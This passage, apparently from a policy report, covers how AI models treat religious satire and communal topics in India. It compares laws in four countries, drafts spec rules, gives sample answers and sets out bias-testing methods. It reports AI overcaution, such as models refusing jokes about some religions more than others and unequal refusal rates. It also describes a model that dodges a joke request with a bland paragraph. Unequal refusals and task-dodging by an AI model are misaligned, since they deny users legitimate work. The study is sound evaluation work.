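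The study doesn't establish why this happened. Developers may have trained the models to be careful about certain leaders, or the models may have been trained on online text that rarely mocks them. Restrictive countries also differ from free ones in many other ways, and ten countries is a small sample. The researchers tested political satire, not religious jokes, and chose countries that the organisation Freedom House rates "free" or "not free". India, which it has rated "partly free" since 2021, fits neither group.

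Even so, the finding weakens the case for a single rule as well as the case for local ones. A single global model can gradually end up applying the strictest country's rule to everyone. Withholding content by country at least limits the restriction to the country whose law requires it. But courts can undermine that limit, as the Delhi High Court did when it ordered platforms to remove material about Swami Ramdev worldwide.

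### Can one model serve people who disagree?

Some researchers think developers can avoid much of this choice by building models that represent many points of view, which they call pluralistic alignment. (Alignment is the work of making AI behave as people intend.) *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms.

An Overton-pluralistic model includes the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable. If someone asks whether Ram ate meat, the model gives the disputed verses and explains how scholars and devotees read them.

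A steerable model adopts a perspective when someone asks for it. It can explain Muharram as a Shia believer would, then answer the next question as a historian.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of Indians held a certain view about cow slaughter, a model matched to Indians would express that view in about 70 per cent of its answers on the subject.

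The Overton form suits most questions about religion, although someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the developer includes only answers that are acceptable in one country, it may exclude the views of atheists or members of a small sect. Steerable models suit essays and prayers. The distributional form is useful for simulating an opinion survey but bad for answering citizens' questions. Even if most Hindus believed that a temple stood beneath a certain mosque, that would not be evidence of what archaeologists found. A distributional model would also rarely give a minority's view, even to a member of that minority.

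Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary alignment training narrows the range of a model's answers. They tested models on survey questions before and after this training, and the models generally matched the spread of human opinion less well afterward.

Later work by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), supports the concern. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, including India, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. They argue that developers can't correct this just by asking more people to rate answers, because the answers are too similar. If a model drafts two equally bland jokes about Ganesha, an Indian rater can't show a preference for a sharper joke or a more reverent one.

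Another approach adds local knowledge without building a separate national model. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues connected a large model to several small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The large model can summarise the small models' comments, or rely on one of them when a user asks for that community's perspective. Developers can add another small model for a missing community. An Indian version could use Dalit, Sikh and Tamil Christian models instead of a single model of "Indian culture". Its developers would still need a rule for choosing the communities, and a small model trained on published text might reflect the views of a community's leaders better than those of its dissidents.

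None of this settles how a model should respond to a request for a joke. A model can describe five views of Ganesha in one answer, but when a sceptic asks for a comic verse about him, it has to either write the verse or refuse. Letting each user steer the model is the only form of pluralism that helps here, and it requires devotees to accept that other people will receive such jokes.

### The Ganesha verse in four countries

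Suppose four students post the verse comparing Ganesha to a corrupt clerk, each in a different country, without malice and with no crowd nearby.

In the United States the post is plainly lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that New York could not ban Roberto Rossellini's film *The Miracle* as "sacrilegious". In 1969 it held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so.

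Section 166 of Germany's criminal code punishes public insults to other people's beliefs with up to three years in prison, but only if the insult is capable of disturbing the public peace. In 2006 a German court gave a man a suspended one-year sentence for stamping the Quran's name on toilet paper and sending it to mosques and news organisations, a far more serious insult than four lines about a god's love of sweets.

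Indonesia is the riskiest of the four. In 2024 a court there jailed the comedian Aulia Rakhman for seven months over a joke about people named Muhammad. In January 2026 a new criminal code replaced the blasphemy provision. The new code punishes hostility or hatred towards a religion in Indonesia, and incitement against its followers. A mild joke arguably expresses neither hostility nor hatred, but the courts have had less than a year to interpret it. Hinduism is one of Indonesia's recognised religions, so the law protects it, though most of the well-known prosecutions have concerned Islam.

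| Country | What can make religious mockery a crime | Longest prison term | The verse, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Deliberate and malicious intention to outrage believers | 3 years | Probably lawful, but police may open a case |
| United States | Intended and likely incitement to imminent lawless action | Depends on the offence | Lawful |
| Germany | An insult capable of disturbing the public peace | 3 years | Almost certainly lawful |
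| Indonesia | Hostility or hatred towards a religion, or incitement against it | 3 years, or 5 for publishing it | Arguably lawful, but risky |

The four laws differ much more in their wording than in how they apply to this verse. None clearly forbids it, and General Comment 34 would protect it in all four countries. The students face different risks mainly because police in India and Indonesia are more likely to act on a complaint.

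### The verse under each design

A single worldwide rule treats all four students equally, but how good the results are depends on the rule. All four get the verse if the rule permits jokes about gods. A ban on offending believers would deny it to all of them, including the American whose constitution protects it.

Under a common minimum with local defaults, the model also writes the verse in each country. The Indian and Indonesian students might get an extra sentence about legal risk, which they could tell the model to leave out in future. But a local default could also lead the model to substitute something else, such as a respectful hymn for a student who asked for satire. The minimum should therefore allow defaults to change how the model fulfills a request, but not to make it refuse or replace the request.

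Withholding by country should make no difference in any of the four places, because none of their laws clearly prohibits the verse. If an Indian court made a valid order against the verse or something very close to it, the model would tell the student in Pune that the order prevented it from writing the verse, but the student in Berlin would still get it. The duty to give notice would also make it harder for a cautious company to withhold all jokes about Hindu gods in India, because the company would have no law or order to cite.

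If users and operators choose the rules, an ordinary chatbot will provide the verse to anyone who asks. The temple trust's chatbot can decline, but should suggest that the user try elsewhere. The rules don't depend on the country, so a Hindu family in Jakarta can have a reverent chatbot and an atheist in Varanasi can have an irreverent one. This approach protects believers from mockery they didn't ask for, but does nothing for those who object to other people being able to get it.

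If each country has its own model, what the model refuses depends on who trains it. An Indian model might refuse the verse but write a similar one about Muhammad, and an Indonesian model might do the reverse. Each would look reasonable to most people in its own country. A student whose request was refused would find it hard to tell whether the cause was a law, a minister's wishes or the preferences of the people who rated the training examples.

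## How would the rules be written and tested?

A developer that chooses a common minimum with local defaults must word the minimum so that two raters would apply it the same way, then test whether its model follows it in Hindi as well as in English. The draft rules in this section separate attacks on people from attacks on beliefs, and most of the disagreement about them concerns hard settings, such as a procession or a riot in progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have built political bias tests that provide much of the method for checking such rules. Both tests focus on American politics, and neither company appears to have published a version for Indian religion.

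### Seven draft rules

These rules are illustrations, which no developer has adopted.

| Draft rule (illustration) | Who can change it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not degrade people for their religion or caste. Mocking or criticising a god, prophet, scripture or custom does not by itself degrade its followers. | Nobody | Shield sacred figures from ridicule too |
| 2. Do not write text that urges or threatens violence or discrimination, or that the user wants in order to frighten a group. | Nobody | Refuse all religious slogans and polemic during unrest |
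| 3. On a disputed event, attribute allegations and say what courts or inquiries found and what they left open. | Operators can exclude the topic but cannot order a false account | Decline to discuss disputed events |
| 4. Fit the text to its setting. Ask about the event if the answer would change the text, but not about the user's motives. | Operators and users | Judge the words alone |
| 5. Treat matched requests about different religions, castes and parties alike. | Operators, if they tell users | Be stricter when a powerful group mocks a weaker one |
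| 6. Translate supplied text in full, without softening it, unless the user reveals a plan to harm someone. | Nobody | Ask for a reason before translating hateful text |
| 7. Say so when declining a request or leaving something out. | Nobody | Quietly supply something milder |

Many believers would prefer the alternative to rule 1, and a user loses little by going without a joke. But the drafter would need a list of sacred figures, and any list would start new disputes. Many Dalit Buddhists, for example, revere B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, but he was also a politician, and voters must be free to mock politicians. A compromise is for the model to write mild jokes by default and satire when a user asks for it.

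Contempt for a minority can be more dangerous than contempt for a majority, which is a good argument for the alternative to rule 5. But a national ranking of groups would be wrong in some places, such as Punjab, where Sikhs are the majority. Rule 2 can already account for a group's vulnerability when it makes violence more likely, without making jokes about one religion harder to get.

A developer might reasonably tighten rule 2 for a few days in a district where mobs are killing people. The Oversight Board accepted a similar emergency measure for a video from Odisha. The developer should announce the measure, confine it to the district and set an end date.

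### Five questions in order

A model applying these rules would work through five questions:

1. Does the text attack people, or only a belief?
2. Does it urge or threaten harm?
3. Does it depend on a disputed fact, and if so, what have courts or inquiries found?
4. What is the setting: study, satire, worship, a campaign or live unrest?
5. Would the same request about another religion get the same answer?

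The first two questions come before the third because the request usually contains the evidence needed to answer them, and their answers can be enough to decide the response. If a user wants a leaflet calling a saint's devotees vermin, the model can decline without considering who built the shrine. The third question rarely leads to a refusal, but it determines what an honest answer has to include.

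Setting can make the earlier answers more permissive or stricter. A novelist may need a bigoted character to say something vile, and a teacher may need an example of propaganda, labelled as such. But a chant that is innocent elsewhere can become a threat outside a mosque.

The fifth question is a check on the other four. A model can try swapping "Hindu" and "Muslim" in a request, but it may wrongly predict how it would respond. The developer therefore has to send the model both versions and compare the answers.

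### What to borrow from the Press Council

Indian journalists have had written rules for covering communal violence since 1969. OpenAI's Spec already tells models to follow relevant professional norms, so a drafter can use these rules without adding a new principle. The most complete source is the Press Council of India's *Norms of Journalistic Conduct* (2022). The Council is a statutory body that can censure a newspaper but cannot fine it.

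The Press Council of India reminded the media of its norm on communal clashes during the Delhi riots, according to Business Standard's *Press Council advises media not to glorify Delhi violence* (2020). It was still applying the 2022 edition of its norms in March 2026, when it advised newspapers on covering elections in Assam, Kerala and other states (Daily Excelsior's *Press Council of India asks print media to follow poll reporting*).

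Several of the norms would work well in a spec. A newspaper that relies on an FIR must say so, say that a court has yet to decide whether the account is true, and print the other side's version. Headlines must match the story and attribute any allegation. Journalists should not mention the religion of an accused person or a victim when it has nothing to do with the crime, or falsely give a "communal colour" to an incident that happens to involve two communities. They should also remember that a word's connotations can vary by place and language.

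Two parts of the norm on communal clashes are less suitable. It tells newspapers to avoid giving the number of victims from each community. Leaving out these numbers may prevent revenge attacks on the night of a riot, but twenty years later it would hide who suffered most. The norm also asks newspapers to report violence in a way that does not undermine confidence in the "law and order machinery". A model that followed this advice could not give an honest account of a riot in which the police stood by. However, another paragraph of the norm says that the media owe the future a record of events as "simple untailored facts". A spec should adopt that paragraph and apply the rule on victim numbers only while violence continues.

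The Council's norms on mockery conflict. One permits a caricature of a deity "to depict a political scenario", which would cover the verse comparing Ganesha to a corrupt clerk. Under others, newspapers should not show religious characters in an adverse light if this would offend the "large sections" of society that revere them. That wording protects a god with millions of worshippers better than the saint of a small sect. The Council's 1969 guidelines, which it largely repeated in 1993 after the destruction of the Babri Masjid, also condemn insulting references to religions and apparently to their founders, though Hinduism has no single founder. A rater who read these rules together could easily allow the joke about Ganesha and forbid one about Muhammad.

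India's Programme Code bars cable television programmes that contain an "attack on religions or communities", according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2021). The code treats criticism of a doctrine and abuse of a people as the same offence, a confusion that rule 1 tries to prevent.

### Answers to the six requests

For a joke about Ganesha, the model can write the four lines that the student in Pune posted. A bare request for a joke about Muhammad could draw on a traditional story in which God first asks for fifty daily prayers, and the Prophet keeps returning until the number is five:

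> Fifty prayers a day, and he got it down to five. Nobody in Chandni Chowk has ever bargained ninety per cent off.

Chandni Chowk is a market in Old Delhi. The joke is affectionate, and gentler than a verse calling a god corrupt. If a model writes satire about Ganesha when asked, it should also write satire about the Prophet when asked. Some drafters would allow only affectionate jokes, whatever the religion. That rule is even-handed, but it would leave satirists with very little.

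The critical essay on a scripture is easier. Asked to criticise the Laws of Manu, the model might begin:

The Laws of Manu set the penalty for an insult by the speaker's rank, so they protect rank rather than honour. A Brahmin who defames a Shudra pays twelve coins, while a Shudra who grossly abuses a man of the higher classes is to lose his tongue.

The essay attacks a text and cites as evidence a passage that readers can look up. The model should be just as willing to criticise the Quran's verse on disobedient wives. Drafters may disagree about whether to add the defenders' reply, such as the argument that the laws the essay criticises were often not enforced. Adding it by default would help a reader who had not heard it, but the student asked for a critical essay and can ask for the other side next, so a one-line offer to supply it is enough.

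Someone who asks who was to blame for a riot last night needs a different kind of answer from someone asking about Gujarat in 2002. For an invented riot still in the news, the model could write:

> It isn't clear yet who started the fighting. Police say it began when stones hit a procession, but residents say marchers attacked a shop first. The district hospital reports two deaths. Police have opened a case against eleven people, but a police case is only an accusation.

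For Gujarat, the model should give the deaths in each community, the convictions for particular attacks, and what the Supreme Court did and did not decide about the alleged conspiracy. In the live riot, it is harder to decide whether to give victim numbers by community. The Press Council would omit them, but a family deciding whether to leave a neighbourhood may need to know that the attackers are targeting their community. A sensible default is to omit the numbers from a general summary but give them, with their source, to anyone who asks.

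For the Ram Navami procession, the model could supply slogans and ask about the route:

> "Jai Shri Ram!" "Ram's light at every door!" "Walk with Ram, wish no one harm!" Does the route pass a mosque or church? If it does, I can suggest something suitable for that stretch.

The model should include "Jai Shri Ram" and ask its question in the same reply, rather than wait for the answer. Most processions are peaceful, and an ordinary devotee might reasonably resent having to account for the most familiar words of the festival. This approach also fits the October 2026 Spec as Mowshowitz describes it. A model facing an ambiguous request should try to cover the possibilities and, where necessary, seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. If the organiser answers that the marchers want to frighten worshippers as they leave prayers, rule 2 applies and the model should stop helping with the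 slogans.

An election speech has a more definite use than a joke. A joke may never leave the user's phone, while a campaign worker who asks for a speech presumably wants the candidate to deliver it. If the worker asks for a line urging Hindus to elect a fellow Hindu, the model could write the rest and explain the omission:

> The speech covers the flood wall, the school and the road to the temple. I left out the line asking people to vote for her because she is Hindu. A court could cancel her election if she says it.

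A policy promise, such as job quotas for Christian Dalits, should stay in. Some drafters would include the forbidden line with a warning and let the campaign take legal advice. That respects the user's choice, and the line degrades nobody. The reason to leave it out is that the user has already revealed how the candidate will use it. In a country where such appeals are lawful, the model could write the line.

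The fact-checker needs every word of the hateful post, including the worst one. The model should translate it in full, with a note such as this:

> The fourth word is a slur for circumcised men. English has no exact equivalent, so I have translated it literally and marked it.

The Press Council's 1992 guidance on militants' press notes recommends removing objectionable parts and toning down the language. That suits a newspaper summarising a threat, but it would ruin a fact-check. Drafters may still disagree about translating a leaflet from Marathi into Tamil, since this could give an agitator a new audience. Asking users for a reason would delay honest ones and deter few agitators, who can say that they are fact-checkers. The draft rule therefore accepts some misuse, but a developer could monitor accounts that request many such translations.

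### What an operator can change

The operator of an app for devotees of Ganesha, for example, can have the model write reverently, decline requests for jokes and answer from within the tradition. If a child asks why Ganesha has an elephant's head, the model can tell the story without adding that historians doubt it. The operator cannot have the model call Muslims invaders by nature, invent a court ruling about a temple, or pretend it cannot write jokes. When the model declines a request for a joke, it should say that this app does not offer them.

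OpenAI justifies giving operators broad freedom partly by arguing that overly restrictive rules will make them less competitive in an open market. This argument is reasonable for a devotional app, whose users want the restrictions, but less so for a school's chatbot.

A newsroom would change different defaults. It could tell the model to follow the Press Council's norms, attribute every allegation, and leave victims' religions out of riot reports until an editor approves including them. It could also have the model use the newspaper's preferred name for a disputed site, as long as readers can still tell what stood there. It could not have the model present a softened quotation as exact.

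The newsroom may also publish opinion. OpenAI's models should take a viewpoint only when explicitly asked, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), so a nationalist newspaper would have to ask for a nationalist editorial. The model should not infer a nationalist viewpoint from the newspaper's name and then slant its news summaries as well.

### How OpenAI tests for political bias

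OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural subjects such as parenting. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side. One charged question about the border began, "Our country is being invaded".

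Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting the other
- refusing a political question without good reason

The score ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

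OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers answers on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 per cent of the political answers could have shown signs of bias.

The five-slant design would transfer well to India. A tester could write an angry question about religious conversion from a Hindu nationalist, an angry one from a Christian, a mild version of each, and a neutral one. The list of biases is also useful. For example, Grok's remark that fears for Hinduism were "paranoid" would count as dismissing the user's viewpoint.

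But OpenAI studied American English in detail and has only limited evidence from elsewhere. It reports early results suggesting that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions, and concludes that its framework generalises globally. Finding the same five kinds of bias everywhere would not show that models score similarly everywhere, because the biases may appear far more often in Bengali, or in answers about caste.

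### How Anthropic compares paired requests

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models more directly, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, analysis and humour.

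Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, meant that both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The other two were how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
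| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Refusal rates varied much less, from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of Llama 4's problem.

The ranking is less reliable than the method. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. The Claude models were also tested with Anthropic's standing instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences could affect the results. It repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of judgments about even-handedness. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time.

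By those percentages, the two models were more consistent than people, but not necessarily more accurate. Two models trained on similar text can miss the same things, such as an unfamiliar caste insult. Anthropic's test also focused mainly on American politics. Anthropic graded single answers to short requests, so the test could not detect bias that develops during a long conversation.

Anthropic has since run the test on newer models, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes a different test of 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. A model that refused everything would score 50 per cent on this test but could get full marks on the Indian ministry's.

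An Indian version could pair a threatening slogan with a devotional one, or a call to boycott Muslim shops with a call to boycott French goods. The same two models responded appropriately less often in simulated conversations that imitated organised influence campaigns, at 94 and 90 per cent of the time. A test of slogans should therefore include users who begin politely and mention only in their fourth message that the route passes a mosque.

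### Building matched requests for India

Testers first have to decide which religious figures count as a match. Krishna is a god and Muhammad is a prophet, so it might be defensible for a model to treat them differently. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing Muhammad with Guru Nanak and the Buddha, who were human teachers, and Krishna with Jesus, whom most Christians worship as God. They should also compare Krishna with Muhammad, because that is the comparison Indians complained about.

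Differences in wording can also make a pair of requests a poor comparison. In Hindi, "Krishna ji" and "Hazrat Muhammad" are respectful forms, and a model may respond more cautiously to a request that contains one, so either both requests in a pair should use an honorific or neither should. Speakers of each language should write the requests themselves, since a literal translation from English may sound hostile or strange.

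OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes combining model-generated prompts with review by human experts, which would make a large Indian test affordable. Testing 40 requests across five religions and six languages takes 1,200 prompts. Testers should send each prompt about ten times, because answers vary between attempts. Collecting the resulting 12,000 answers is a small job for a developer.

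### Two hundred pairs

In an invented example, testers send a model 200 matched pairs of requests, with one request in each pair about religion A and the other about religion B. The model refuses 46 of the requests about A and 18 of those about B, including both requests in 12 of the pairs.

| | Refuses B | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses A | 12 | 34 |
| Answers A | 6 | 148 |

Only the 40 pairs where the model refused one request and answered its match are evidence of which religion it favours. In the other pairs it treated both requests the same way, refusing both in 12 and answering both in 148. If the model had no preference, the 40 pairs should split roughly 20 and 20, but they split 34 and 6.

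McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising that split is. The tester takes the difference between the two numbers, subtracts 1 as a correction for small samples (the "continuity correction"), squares the result and divides by the number of one-sided pairs:

(|34 − 6| − 1)² ÷ (34 + 6) = 27² ÷ 40 ≈ 18.2

If the model treated the two religions alike, a value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 18.2 or higher would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the gap. The model refused 23 per cent of requests about A and 9 per cent of those about B, a difference of 14 percentage points. Allowing for the margin of error, the true difference is probably between roughly 8 and 20 points.

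The result does not show why the model treats the religions differently or which refusals were wrong. The model was too strict about A if the 34 requests were harmless jokes, but too lenient about B if they were calls for a boycott. A developer could also close the gap by making the model refuse more requests about B, which would satisfy the test but make the chatbot worse. Testers need to read the 40 one-sided pairs before recommending a change.

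Testers also need to check that the pairs are independent evidence. Two hundred requests made by slightly rewording ten jokes contain much less information than 200 different ones. Running many comparisons can also produce false alarms. Six religions make 15 pairings, and testing each in eight languages takes 120 tests. A perfectly fair model would be expected to fail about six of them at the 5 per cent level. They should say in advance which comparisons matter most, and repeat any surprising result with new requests.

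### Equal refusals, unequal answers

Now suppose the developer corrects the imbalance in refusals. The model refuses 20 requests about each religion, including 12 pairs where it refuses both. That leaves 8 one-sided refusals for each religion, so McNemar's test shows no difference.

That leaves 172 pairs in which the model answered both requests. Imagine that raters find the joke about B funnier in 110 pairs, the joke about A funnier in 40, and the two equally funny in 22. In these pairs, users asking about A get an answer as often as users asking about B, but usually a worse one. Applying the same formula to the 150 pairs with a winner gives about 31.7, which is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the refusals in the first test.

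A careless grader can miss uneven treatment within a pair of answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes passed a pair as even-handed although one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got a noticeably clearer and more persuasive argument. Claude graded those pairs as not even-handed. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4's answers.

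A model asked for a joke about religion might avoid the task by politely writing a paragraph about respecting all faiths. Graders should therefore record whether the answer did the task before they score its quality. They can count the specific passages an essay cites, and a second translator can check whether an insult in a translation is as strong as in the original.

### When raters disagree

Human raters should check the model graders, especially on insults that take local knowledge to recognise. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. A report of slant is more persuasive when it comes from people on the favoured side. An Indian test should therefore ask Hindus whether an answer is unfair to Muslims, and Muslims whether one is unfair to Hindus.

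Choosing raters who represent a religious community is difficult. Ten Brahmin men from Delhi would not represent Hindus, and a panel chosen by clerics would not represent Muslims. Each panel should include women, several castes and sects, devout and lapsed members, and people who have left the religion. Das and colleagues note that ordinary crowd-sourced labelling suffers from raters' limited expertise, their dismissal of religious faiths and the underrepresentation of minorities. Their contributors supported their explanations with religious texts, oral histories and experience. Such written explanations let a developer distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in values.

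Raters should say separately whether the text offended them and whether it degraded the people who hold the belief. Under rule 1, only the second answer can lead to a refusal.

An average can hide the most important disagreement. Suppose 10 Sikhs and 20 other people rate a joke about Guru Nanak, and eight of the Sikhs and two of the others say it degrades Sikhs. That is 33 per cent of all raters but 80 per cent of the Sikh raters. The developer should publish both figures and the raters' reasons. The Sikh raters may have recognised an old insult that the others did not know, in which case the model should stop using it. They may instead think that any joke about the Guru degrades Sikhs, which is an objection to rule 1 itself. The developer would then have to defend or change the rule, and in either case the joke would be a better example for the spec than one on which every rater agreed.
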